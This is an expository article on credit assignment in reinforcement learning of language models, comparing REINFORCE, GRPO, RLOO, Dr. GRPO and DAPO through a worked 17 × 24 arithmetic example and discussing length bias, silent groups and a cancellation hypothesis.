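# Credit between sampled responses and credit within them in the training of language models

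## Rewarding a response and finding what earned the reward

Reinforcement learning methods train a program by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use them on language models that have already learned to predict text. One purpose is to improve a model's work on problems where a computer can check the result, such as those in mathematics and programming. The model writes one or more responses to a problem, a checker scores each response, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

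The score applies to the whole response, which can run to thousands of words. Some of those words may have led to the right answer, some may have made no difference, and some may have made a wrong answer more likely. Researchers call telling these apart *credit assignment*. They disagree about how much of it language model training needs and where the information for it should come from.

### From prompt to update

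A language model works on *tokens*, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a digit. Given a *prompt*, the question or task, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats this until it draws a special token that ends the response. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Here the action is the next token, and the situation, or *state*, is the prompt plus everything written so far. A *rollout* is one complete sampled response, including any reasoning before the answer.

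The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set out. For a prompt x and a response made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, under a policy π:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Taking the logarithm of this product gives the log-probability of a response as the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Making a response more likely therefore means changing the probabilities of its individual tokens.

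Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and the policy produces four rollouts. A checker compares each final answer with the correct one, 408, and gives the rollouts rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0. Each of these is an *outcome reward*, one score for a whole rollout. In *Training LLMs using RL*, Feng compares this to teaching a fifth-grader mathematics by marking only her final answer and ignoring her working.

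A *process reward* scores an intermediate step instead. Such scores are harder to obtain. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, observes that nobody has a great way to score individual tokens, so people who want process rewards usually score whole sentences, and that questions like "did the code pass its tests?" can't be answered until the response is complete. Where good process rewards exist, the trainer can reduce noise in the update by leaving out of each token's weight any rewards that came before it, since the token cannot have influenced them. A single reward at the end doesn't allow this, because every token comes before it.

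The *update* changes the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that fix its probabilities, so as to raise the expected reward. There is an obstacle here: the checker sits outside the network, and its verdict is not a function that one can differentiate with respect to the parameters. Feng's derivation gets round this in a few lines. The expected reward J is a sum over all possible responses, each contributing its probability times its reward, and only the probability depends on the parameters. The gradient of a probability (the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest) equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The gradient of J is therefore an average over sampled responses, and sampling is something that the trainer can actually do:

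∇J = average over rollouts of R × [∇log π(y₁ | x) + ∇log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

This estimator, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. It gives every token of a rollout the same multiplier, R. Jang shows that when the only reward comes at the end, treating the response as a single action gives the same update as treating it as thousands of small ones. In the arithmetic example, the two correct rollouts push up the probability of every token they contain, and the two wrong ones, with R = 0, contribute nothing to the update. The estimate is right on average, but Feng warns that it can vary enormously from one batch of samples to the next.

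### Value and advantage

Better weights than the raw reward exist in theory, and two definitions lead to them. The *value* of a partial response is the expected final reward if the current policy continues from there. When the reward is 1 or 0, the value is simply the chance of success: a value of 0.2 means that if the policy finished the response from that point a hundred times, about twenty of the attempts would end in the right answer. The *advantage* of a token is how much better it is than the policy's average from the same point. In symbols, for a state s and a next token a:

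V(s) = expected final reward when the policy continues from s

Q(s, a) = expected final reward when the next token is a and the policy continues after it

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

For example, suppose that at some point the policy has only two possible next tokens. One has probability 1/3 and leads to success 80 per cent of the time, and the other has probability 2/3 and leads to success 50 per cent of the time. The value of that point is 1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 0.6. The tokens' advantages are +0.2 and −0.1, which average to zero when weighted by the tokens' probabilities, as advantages always do.

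The trainer may subtract the value from each token's weight without biasing the update. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give the short proof. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so a push of equal weight on all of them cancels out on average. Any reference level that depends only on the text so far will do, and a level subtracted for this purpose is a *baseline*. With the value as the baseline, the formula becomes the *policy gradient* in its most useful form:

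∇J = average over rollouts of [A₁ ∇log π(y₁ | x) + A₂ ∇log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

The update raises each token's log-probability in proportion to the token's advantage. A negative advantage lowers the log-probability, and an advantage of zero adds nothing to the update. Over unlimited rollouts, this version gives the same average update as the version with one reward for all tokens. The two differ in noise, and so in how many rollouts a trainer needs to detect the useful part of the update.

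Value and advantage are both defined relative to a particular policy. An arithmetic slip lowers the expected reward only a little if the policy nearly always corrects its slips, and by much more if it seldom does. The right credit for the same sentence therefore changes as training changes the policy.

### The credit assignment problem

The problem predates language models by several decades. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky (1961) raised it for programs that play chess or checkers, where the result is clear at the end of the game but depends on a vast number of decisions. He thought that dividing the credit equally, so that each of a million decisions receives a millionth, would work only in special cases where the decisions are sufficiently independent of one another, and that machines with such independent decisions were correspondingly weak at solving problems. For harder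 tasks, he wanted a local definition of success, so that a learner could credit a subgoal when it reached one.

The title of Sutton's 1984 dissertation at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, names the problem. "Temporal" distinguishes it from structural credit assignment, the question of which parameters inside a network deserve credit. Sutton's *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988) analysed a way of learning from changes in a prediction, without waiting for the outcome. In his example, a forecaster gives the chance of rain on Saturday each day. If the forecast rises from 50 per cent on Monday to 75 per cent on Tuesday, a learner can immediately raise its forecast for days like Monday. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 had already done this with its evaluations of successive positions, though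 Sutton thought that nobody had properly understood why it worked.

Later authors have restated Minsky's question many times. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) collect six versions in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They find that the versions share an informal meaning, which is how much a past action contributed to an observed outcome, but that the mathematics is discussed far less. Researchers usually use values to stand in for an action's influence, and it remains unclear where a general measure of influence ends and credit begins.

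Language-model trainers commonly sample a group of rollouts from one prompt and compare their rewards. Assigning credit then means finding both which rollouts did better or worse than the others and which tokens or steps inside one rollout raised or lowered its chance of success. Mishra and colleagues call these two kinds of information *inter-rollout credit* and *intra-rollout credit*. They show that Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that compares each rollout's reward with the group's average, supplies only inter-rollout credit when there is a single final reward. If a rollout succeeds because of one good step in the middle, GRPO reinforces its preamble and filler just as strongly as that step.

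How much this matters depends partly on the length of the response. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey by Zhang (2026), reports that a response to a grade-school problem takes around 500 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, averages about 23,000 on problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. Models that act as agents, browsing the web or repairing software over dozens of turns, routinely pass 100,000. Length matters partly because, in Jang's variance calculation, the noise in the update includes a term for every pair of tokens. In the worst case, where all those terms are positive, their total grows with the square of the length, though in practice they may partly cancel. A response of 500 tokens has about 125,000 such pairs, and one of 23,000 tokens has about 264 million.

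*InT* (2026), a paper on having models propose corrections to their own reasoning, cites earlier findings that failed rollouts are on average 10,000 to 15,000 tokens longer than successful ones. Failed rollouts often start correctly and may contain many correct steps before the first error. A negative weight applied to the whole rollout makes those correct steps less likely along with the error, and it doesn't indicate what the model should have written instead.

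### Five steps to 408

The first of the four rollouts for 17 × 24 earned a reward of 1, but it reached the answer indirectly. The table divides it into five steps and gives the chance of success after each. These chances are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Step | What the rollout contains | Chance of success afterwards | Step advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The prompt alone | 0.5 | |
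| 1. Good decomposition | "24 is 20 + 4, so 17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 × 4." | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| 2. Filler | "Now to work these out in turn." | 0.7 | 0 |
| 3. Slip | "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58." | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 4. Slip caught | "Wait, 17 × 4 is 68." | 0.9 | +0.7 |
| 5. Answer | "340 + 68 = 408." | 1.0 | +0.1 |

Each step advantage is the chance of success after the step minus the chance before it. The policy gradient would use these numbers to make the decomposition more likely, leave the filler's probability unchanged, make the slip less likely and strongly encourage the correction. From this rollout alone, an outcome reward of 1 applied to every token would encourage all five steps equally, including the slip. Over many rollouts the slip would still become less likely, since four out of five rollouts that reach this point go on to fail and earn no reward.

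The correction receives the largest credit in the table, larger than the decomposition that made the problem tractable. Credit is defined relative to the policy's average from the current position, and after the slip the policy had only a 20 per cent chance of recovering, so a step that recovers is far above that average. The slip had created this bad position, and the two steps together moved the chance of success from 0.7 to 0.9.

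The five advantages add up to +0.5, which is the reward of 1 minus the starting value of 0.5. This is no accident of the chosen numbers. When the policy appends a token, the next state is just the old text with that token on the end; *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) writes this as a transition with probability 1. Nothing else can happen, so the expected reward after choosing a token equals the value of the longer text: Q(s, a) = V(s′), where s′ is the new state. If no reward arrives before the end, the advantage is then a plain difference, V(s′) − V(s). The same holds for a step made of many tokens, because the values in the middle of the step cancel. Write V₀ for the starting value, V₁ to V₄ for the values after the first four steps, and R for the final reward:

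(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + (V₃ − V₂) + (V₄ − V₃) + (R − V₄) = R − V₀

Every value except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This is a telescoping sum. Sutton used the same identity in 1988 to rewrite the error of a forecast (the outcome minus the prediction) as a sum of the changes between successive predictions.

If some rewards arrive along the way, and late rewards count as much as early ones, the advantages add up to the total reward minus the starting value. When chance events outside the policy affect the outcome, the advantages in a single rollout may not add up to this amount, though they still do on average. Zhang points out that when a model uses tools, the next state depends on what a web page contains or how a program runs. For example, a sensible search query may hit a server that is down, which lowers the chance of success although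 the query was a good choice. The observed change in value includes this bad luck, whereas the advantage of the query is an average over everything the server might have done.

Even where the identity holds exactly, a correct total is no evidence that any individual step credit is correct, because Sutton's rewriting works for any sequence of predictions, accurate or not. Suppose someone wrongly believed that the chance of success in the first rollout stayed at 0.5 until the last step and then jumped to 1.0. The step credits would be 0, 0, 0, 0 and +0.5. These also add up to +0.5, but they don't reflect the slip or its correction.

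In practice, the column of chances that would determine the right division of credit is unknown. Han and Hu note that a token's advantage is often difficult to estimate because this would require learning a value function over partial responses. *ASTERISM* (2026), a paper on models that take several images as input, lists several substitutes that researchers have tried: a critic (a second model that predicts values), fresh continuations sampled from intermediate steps, and process reward models, which score the steps themselves. The starting value is much easier to estimate. The rewards 1, 0, 1 and 0 average 0.5, and subtracting this from the first rollout's reward gives its total credit of +0.5 without any estimates for the five steps.

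## What comparing a group of responses measures

For the four rollouts on 17 × 24, subtracting the average reward of 0.5 from the first rollout's reward gave its total credit of +0.5. GRPO builds its whole update from this subtraction. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method as an alternative to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), then the usual algorithm for this kind of training. Unlike GRPO, PPO trains a critic alongside the policy. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) notes that PPO typically has to load up to four models at once: the policy, a reference model, the critic and a model that supplies the rewards.

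### From REINFORCE to GRPO

With a single reward R at the end, REINFORCE gives every token the weight R. GRPO subtracts a baseline from it, the mean reward of a group of G rollouts from the same prompt, which estimates the prompt's value. The estimated advantage of rollout i is then

Âᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread:

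Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

Every token of rollout i receives this number. Mishra and colleagues state this result as a theorem on uniform credit. Their proof requires only that the reward still to come is the same at every position and that the trainer computes the baseline once for the whole group, so neither part of the subtraction depends on the token.

In the arithmetic example, the rewards 1, 0, 1 and 0 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting the mean gives advantages of +0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and −0.5, and dividing by the standard deviation scales them to +1, −1, +1 and −1. Before scaling, each of the five steps in the first rollout therefore gets +0.5, although the true advantages of all five add up to +0.5. Even the slip gets +0.5, though its true advantage was −0.5.

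Credit is uniform within a response when the whole response has a single reward, but a trainer with finer scores can still compare responses within a group. *DeepSeekMath* included a variant in which a process reward model scores each step. The trainer normalises these scores across the group and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, this variant did better than the version with one reward per response.

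### Learning from disagreement

The unscaled advantages in a group always add up to zero, because the rewards add up to G times their mean. Dividing all the advantages by the same number doesn't change this, so the positive advantages of the successes still balance the negative advantages of the failures.

For rewards of 1 and 0, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, turn this into an exact formula for the update. Suppose that k of the G rollouts are correct, and write σ for the standard deviation of the rewards, which equals √(k(G − k))/G. Each correct rollout gets a weight of (1 − k/G)/σ and each incorrect one gets −(k/G)/σ. Adding up the k correct and G − k incorrect contributions and dividing by G gives

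update = σ × (average gradient of the correct rollouts − average gradient of the incorrect rollouts)

where a rollout's gradient is that of its whole log-probability. The formula leaves out the refinements that later parts of this section cover, such as corrections for response length.

Group comparison therefore measures the difference between the average success and the average failure on one prompt. If all the rollouts open with the same sentence, its tokens contribute equally to both averages and cancel out. Once the rollouts diverge, the formula does not distinguish a useful sentence from a useless one in the same response.

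When k is 0 or G, every advantage is zero and the group adds nothing to the update. If all four rollouts for 17 × 24 had reached 408, the slip in the first would still have lowered its chance of success by 0.5, and the correction would still have raised it by 0.7, but neither would have affected the GRPO update. The same happens when every rollout fails, even if one goes wrong only in its last line.

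If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, the chance of such a *silent group*, as Bay and Yearick call it, is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

For p = 0.5 and four rollouts, this is one in eight. For p = 0.05 and eight rollouts, it is about 66 per cent. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems that includes Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts at each problem. They calculate that 44 per cent of groups of eight would be silent, and 17 per cent of groups of 64. About 11 per cent of the problems had a success rate of exactly 0 or 1, and they treat these as silent at any group size. That assumption is too strong for a live policy, since a model with a true success rate of 1 per cent on a problem has about an even chance of failing all 64 attempts.

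In the training runs reported in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), which used groups of eight responses, easy prompts contributed to an average of 5.26 updates per run and the hardest class of prompts to 2.14. When a hard prompt produced a mixed group, GRPO's division by the standard deviation scaled its advantages up by about 17 per cent more than those of easy prompts. Hard prompts were therefore at a disadvantage mainly because they produced usable comparisons less often.

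One remedy is to replace groups whose responses all succeed or all fail. *DAPO* (2025), short for Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization, keeps sampling prompts until the batch contains only groups with both successes and failures. The discarded groups would have added nothing to the gradient, so this works much like using a larger batch. In a series of runs with Qwen2.5-32B, adding this filter raised the AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50 per cent, the largest gain of any single change. Each run also included the previous changes, so the results don't show the filter's effect on plain GRPO.

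*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) cautions that the filter requires extra rollouts. According to *DAPO*, the additional sampling need not slow training much, because a few very long responses usually take up most of the generation time. The filter finds more groups whose responses receive different rewards, but it doesn't extract any more information from each rollout.

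### Why uniform credit is right on average

Even if a harmful slip gets a weight of +0.5 in one rollout, training over many rollouts doesn't build on that error, provided that the baseline doesn't depend on the action it helps to score.

Take a token y, and write s for the text before it. Among all the rollouts that begin with s followed by y, the average reward is Q(s, y), by definition. Since Q(s, y) = A(s, y) + V(s), the average weight that uniform credit gives the token, with a fixed baseline b, is

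Q(s, y) − b = A(s, y) + [V(s) − b]

The bracket depends only on the text so far, so it cancels on average like any other baseline:

Σ π(y | s) × [V(s) − b] × ∇log π(y | s) = [V(s) − b] × ∇ Σ π(y | s) = [V(s) − b] × ∇1 = 0

Only the true advantage is left.

The table applies this to the first rollout, with the baseline fixed at 0.5. The "average weight" column averages the weights of all rollouts that share the text up to and including the step.

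| Step | True advantage | Value before the step, minus 0.5 | Average weight | Weight in this rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Good decomposition | +0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| 2. Filler | 0 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| 3. Slip | −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| 4. Slip caught | +0.7 | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| 5. Answer | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The slip's average weight is negative because four in five of the rollouts that contain it fail. The filler's average weight is +0.2, but this does not favour padding over the alternatives. The policy already had a 70 per cent chance of success at that point, and everything it could have written there has the same average weight of +0.2. Raising all the alternatives equally leaves their probabilities unchanged.

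The drawback is variance in the weight each sentence receives. The filler gets +0.5 in 70 per cent of the rollouts that pass through it and −0.5 in the rest, a standard deviation of about 0.46. Exact credit would give it 0 every time. Estimating its average weight with a standard error of 0.05 would take about 84 rollouts through that sentence. The slip's weight has a standard deviation of 0.4. A response of 20,000 tokens contains many such sentences, and their errors can add up, as in Jang's worst case, though some researchers expect most of them to cancel over a large batch. A critic would reduce the noise by estimating the value at each point, but would introduce errors of its own.

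### Where practical GRPO adds bias

The proof assumes that the baseline is independent of the scored rollout, that samples are drawn fresh from the current policy, and that the terms for each token are simply summed. In practice, GRPO departs from all three assumptions, and the effects of these departures differ greatly.

The mildest departure is that the group mean includes the rollout's own reward. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), the method that Ahmadian and colleagues recommend, subtracts the mean of the other rewards instead. For the first rollout the others are 0, 1 and 0, so its advantage is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, explains that leaving the rollout out makes the baseline independent of it and keeps the estimate exactly unbiased. The two advantages differ only by a constant. If bᵢ is the mean of the other rewards, the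 group's total is Rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ, and therefore

Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G) = (G − 1)/G × (Rᵢ − bᵢ)

With four rollouts the factor is 3/4, and 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, as before. Including the rollout's own reward shortens the average update by a quarter without changing its direction. A larger learning rate can offset this. This holds before the division by the standard deviation.

Dividing by σ changes what the training maximises. The update for a prompt becomes σ times the contrast between correct and incorrect rollouts, instead of σ² times. For a fixed contrast, this raises the weight of a group of eight with one success from 44 to 66 per cent of the weight of an evenly split group. GRPO thus gives very hard and very easy prompts more relative weight, although evenly split groups still have the most. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a difficulty bias.

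For very large groups, the method maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to earlier work. An improvement on a prompt with a 5 per cent success rate then counts more than twice as much as the same improvement at 50 per cent.

The size of this shift depends on the group size. Under the large-group formula, the share of the gradient that goes to Big-Math problems with success rates below 10 or above 90 per cent rises from 13.9 to 24.7 per cent. In Bay and Yearick's simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3 to 17.0 per cent. The hardest quarter of the simulated prompts reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it, which suggests that the difficulty bias may sometimes help. But each simulated prompt had its own single parameter, so the result is weak evidence about language models, in which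 learning one problem affects others.

GRPO also averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over responses, which introduces a length bias. If two failed rollouts of 1,000 and 10,000 tokens both have an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.001 in the shorter one and −0.0001 in the longer one. GRPO therefore penalizes each token less in long failures and reinforces each token more in short correct responses. The contributions of a sentence that opens every rollout also no longer cancel across the group, because the sentence's weight in each rollout depends on that rollout's length.

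Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), removes the division by the standard deviation and divides by a constant instead of the response length. They compared the methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer after reward gains had slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made incorrect responses to the test problems substantially shorter.

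Hard questions tend to produce responses that are both long and wrong, so a gap in length between right and wrong answers does not by itself establish the bias. Liu and colleagues offer question difficulty as the explanation for the gap in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose incorrect responses were about 65 per cent longer than its correct ones. Comparisons of training rules on the same base model are more informative. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared rules on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and again found that incorrect responses were much longer than correct ones under GRPO's averaging.

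*DAPO* divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token has the same influence regardless of the length of its response. In the series of runs on AIME, this raised the score from 41 to 42, but the team valued it more for stabilising training. Some dependence on length remains, because the total varies with the rollouts the policy produces.

Advantages that add up to zero over rollouts may not add up to zero over tokens, as *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out. Suppose that two correct rollouts have 1,000 tokens each and two failed ones have 3,000 each. If each token has a weight of +0.5 in the correct rollouts and −0.5 in the failed ones, the weights add up to −2,000, and the failures dominate the update. The paper's method averages the rewards over tokens instead, which gives a baseline of 0.25 and makes the token weights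 balance. The imbalance is not a bias in itself, since the proof above doesn't require token weights to balance. But the proof doesn't cover the new baseline, because that baseline depends on the length of the rollout it scores.

Making several updates from one batch of rollouts adds further bias, because after the first update the rollouts come from an outdated policy. GRPO multiplies each token's term by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Like PPO, it also *clips* the ratio, so a token stops contributing to the update once its probability has moved past a limit, usually 20 per cent, in the direction the advantage pushes it. *DAPO* raises the limit on increases to 28 per cent, because at 20 per cent a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012.

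How much clipping matters depends on how far the policy moves between batches. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping was active less than 5 per cent of the time when training on human preferences, and that removing it made no meaningful difference. *DeepSeekMath* made one update per batch, and *DAPO* made 16.

The ratios are also approximate. An exact correction would use the ratio for the whole response, which is the product of the token ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens had become 1 per cent more likely, that product would be about 21,000, which is far too unstable to use. GRPO uses each token's own ratio instead. A later method, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), uses the geometric mean of the token ratios over the response, which would be 1.01 in this example.

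*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (Min, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the token ratios as preserving fine-grained credit assignment. This is misleading, because a ratio measures how much a token's probability has changed since sampling, not whether the token helped. In the paper's experiments, GRPO and GSPO averaged 39.7 and 39.3 per cent over seven mathematics benchmarks with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and 53.1 and 53.6 per cent with a 4-billion-parameter model.

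Finally, *DeepSeekMath* added a penalty for drifting from a reference model. This deliberately changes the objective, and many later reasoning runs, including *DAPO*'s, omit it. The table lists the main differences between the methods and the weight each gives the first rollout before any adjustment for length.

| Method | Weight of every token in the first rollout | Adjustment for length | Groups with equal rewards |
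|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | +0.67 | None | No update |
| GRPO | +1 | Divides by the response's own length | No update |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.5 | Divides by a constant | No update |
| DAPO | +1 | Divides by the group's total tokens | Replaced by new groups |

All four give the slip and its correction the same weight.

### Mishra and colleagues' further claims

In June 2026, Mishra and colleagues concluded that uniform credit makes GRPO biased in tasks with several turns and a reward at each. GRPO subtracts the value of the prompt from the total reward, but the correct advantage of a later action counts only the rewards still to come and subtracts the value of the current state. They calculate that the estimate is off, on average, by the rewards already received plus the change in value since the start.

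The calculation is right about the advantage estimate, but it doesn't show that the gradient is biased. Both parts of the error depend only on what happened before the action, and the paper's own proof that baselines add no bias shows that such terms average to zero in the gradient. The change in value is the same quantity shown in the third column of the table of average weights. There it arose within a single response, a setting in which Mishra and colleagues call GRPO exact. The noise can grow over many turns, however, because rewards from earlier turns vary between rollouts and have nothing to do with the current action.

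Their other conclusion rests on an experiment. They trained Nemotron-4B, a model from Nvidia, on the grade-school problems of GSM8K with groups of 2, 4 and 8 rollouts and three random seeds for each. Every 50 steps, they took each rollout's contribution to the gradient in selected layers and stacked the contributions into a matrix with one row per rollout. They then computed its *effective rank*, a measure of how many independent directions the rows mainly occupy. From the matrix's singular values, which give its strength along each direction, the measure is

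effective rank = (sum of the singular values)² / (sum of their squares)

This measure is 1 if all the rows lie along one line, and equals the number of rows if they are perpendicular and equally strong. It was about 2 for every group size. Mishra and colleagues infer that each step moves the parameters along only about two directions, and they identify credit assignment as the bottleneck.

The design of the matrix limits what this can show. It has one row per rollout, so its rank can't exceed the number of rollouts. Token-level credit would change how each row weights its tokens but not the number of rows, so the same limit would apply. It could still raise or lower the effective rank within that limit.

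The paper is also inconsistent about the maximum rank. It gives 3 for a group of 4 and 7 for a group of 8, apparently because the advantages add up to zero. But it gives 2 for a group of 2, on the grounds that the rollouts' gradients are independent of each other, and by that reasoning the other limits should be 4 and 8. The rows need not add up to zero when the advantages do, because each row is an advantage multiplied by a different gradient.

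The cause of the low effective rank is unknown. Mishra and colleagues hypothesise that rollouts from one prompt have similar gradients because they share much of their structure, and that this similarity and the zero-sum advantages together concentrate the update. Solutions to a short grade-school problem might resemble one another enough to produce a low effective rank under any credit rule. RLOO, which Mishra and colleagues raise as a possible remedy, can't increase the effective rank for a given group, because it multiplies every row by the same constant and the effective rank doesn't depend on scale.

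Larger groups learned faster in the same experiment, so a constant effective rank does not mean that extra rollouts are wasted. The experiment included no runs with token-level credit. Recomputing the matrix from the same rollouts with different weights on their tokens would directly test whether uniform credit causes the low rank.

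## The case for rewarding whole responses

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to solve competition mathematics without a score for any step of its reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), one rule checked the final answer and another rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and answer inside the right tags. GRPO then gave every token of a response the same credit. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

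Uniform credit is right on average, but that alone doesn't explain why a practical number of rollouts should be enough. One possible explanation is that comparing rollouts separates good tokens from bad ones better than one would expect when every token in a response gets the same weight.

### How shared tokens cancel

A GRPO update often causes "token flipping", making tokens in successful rollouts less likely and tokens in failed rollouts more likely. In *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded each token's log-probability before and after single updates and found that nearly half of the tokens moved against the sign of their own rollout's advantage. The share of tokens that became more likely was very similar in successful and failed rollouts, as was the share that became less likely. Most of the flipping disappeared when they updated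 on successful rollouts alone, so it seems to come from interactions between successes and failures.

Such interactions arise because all tokens share the same parameters. Write gⱼ for the gradient of token j's log-probability, Aⱼ for its weight, η for the step size and N for the number of tokens in the update. To a first approximation,

change in log-probability of token j ≈ (η/N) × [Aⱼ |gⱼ|² + Σ Aₖ (gⱼ · gₖ)]

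where the sum runs over all the other tokens k. The first term is the push from the token's own weight. The second collects the side effects of pushing every other token. If gⱼ and gₖ point in similar directions, raising the probability of one token also raises that of the other.

To find out which pairs of tokens interact, Cheng and colleagues looked only at the gradient of the network's last layer. There the product gⱼ · gₖ splits into two factors. One measures how similar the network's internal representations are at the two positions, and the other depends on the predicted probabilities. For two occurrences of the same token, the second factor is

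(1 − probability at position j) × (1 − probability at position k)

If the policy gave the token a probability of 0.2 in both places, the factor is 0.64, but if the probability was 0.99 in both, the factor is 0.0001. For two different tokens it is usually close to zero. Strong coupling therefore occurs mainly between copies of the same token, when the policy gave it a probability well below 1 in both places. Updating the last layer alone moved about 70 per cent of tokens in the same direction as a full update, so the last layer is only a rough substitute for the whole network.

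The researchers also tested the coupling directly by leaving selected tokens out of an update and measuring how another token's probability changed. Randomly chosen tokens would have raised that probability in about 50 per cent of cases, as expected by chance. Low-confidence copies of the measured token would have raised it in 75 per cent of cases. Tokens that were either low-confidence or copies, but not both, had a weaker effect or none.

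They used plain gradient descent for this test. The first step of Adam, a common optimiser, depends almost entirely on the sign of each parameter's gradient, so it would have hidden differences in gradient size. For the same reason, coupling may sort tokens less cleanly in training runs that use Adam.

The *cancellation hypothesis* is that coupling turns comparison between rollouts into a form of credit within them. Take some feature of a response, such as a phrase or a type of step, and let mᵢ measure how strongly rollout i's gradient points in the direction of that feature. The total push along the feature is the sum of Aᵢmᵢ. Because the advantages in a group add up to zero, subtracting the average m̄ from every mᵢ changes nothing:

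S = Σ Aᵢ mᵢ = Σ Aᵢ (mᵢ − m̄)

This is the covariance between the advantage and the feature, multiplied by the number of rollouts. The table shows it for the four rollouts on 17 × 24, with advantages of +0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and −0.5, where m is 1 if a rollout contains the feature and 0 if it doesn't.

| Rollouts containing the feature | Calculation | Surviving signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 | 0 |
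| 1 and 3 | 0.5 + 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 | 0.5 |

In this group, the signal also equals the feature's frequency among the successes minus its frequency among the failures, which is Bay and Yearick's contrast between correct and incorrect rollouts applied to a single feature. According to the coupling analysis, the feature need not occur at the same point in each rollout. A phrase near the start of one rollout can offset the same phrase near the end of another, as long as the network represents the two contexts similarly.

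The filtering can even give the right sign to a mistake in a successful response. Suppose that both failed rollouts also wrote "17 × 4 = 58" and never noticed the mistake. The mistake then occurs in rollouts 1, 2 and 4, for a signal of 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5. The correction occurs only in rollout 1 and gets +0.5. The update discourages the mistake and encourages the correction, although both had a weight of +0.5 in rollout 1.

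This depends on what the other rollouts contain. If the two failed rollouts had gone wrong elsewhere, the slip would have occurred only in rollout 1 and received the same +0.5 as its correction. Comparing rollouts within a group can't separate two features that occur in exactly the same rollouts.

Small groups also produce chance correlations. A phrase that has no effect on success but appears at random in half of all rollouts has a 1 in 16 chance of appearing in only rollouts 1 and 3, which would give it the full signal of 1.0. Its signal averages zero over many groups, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in a group like this one. In an evenly split group of 16 rollouts, the standard deviation would be 1, while a feature found in every success and no failure would have a signal of 4. Quadrupling the group raises the best possible signal from two to four times the noise. A response of thousands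 of tokens has many features that could match the rewards by chance, and the trainer has to average this noise away over many groups and updates.

### Evidence that useful tokens survive

Coupling could cancel a large part of the update and still not leave the useful part, so Cheng and colleagues examined which tokens gained probability. They made two updates from the same saved model and the same batch, one with only the successful rollouts and one with the usual mixture of successful and failed ones. The first mostly boosted formatting and template tokens. The second gave more of the total boost to nouns, verbs and words that link steps of reasoning. This fits the hypothesis, because successful and failed responses tend to share their formatting. However, a token's part of speech is weak evidence of whether it helped to solve the problem.

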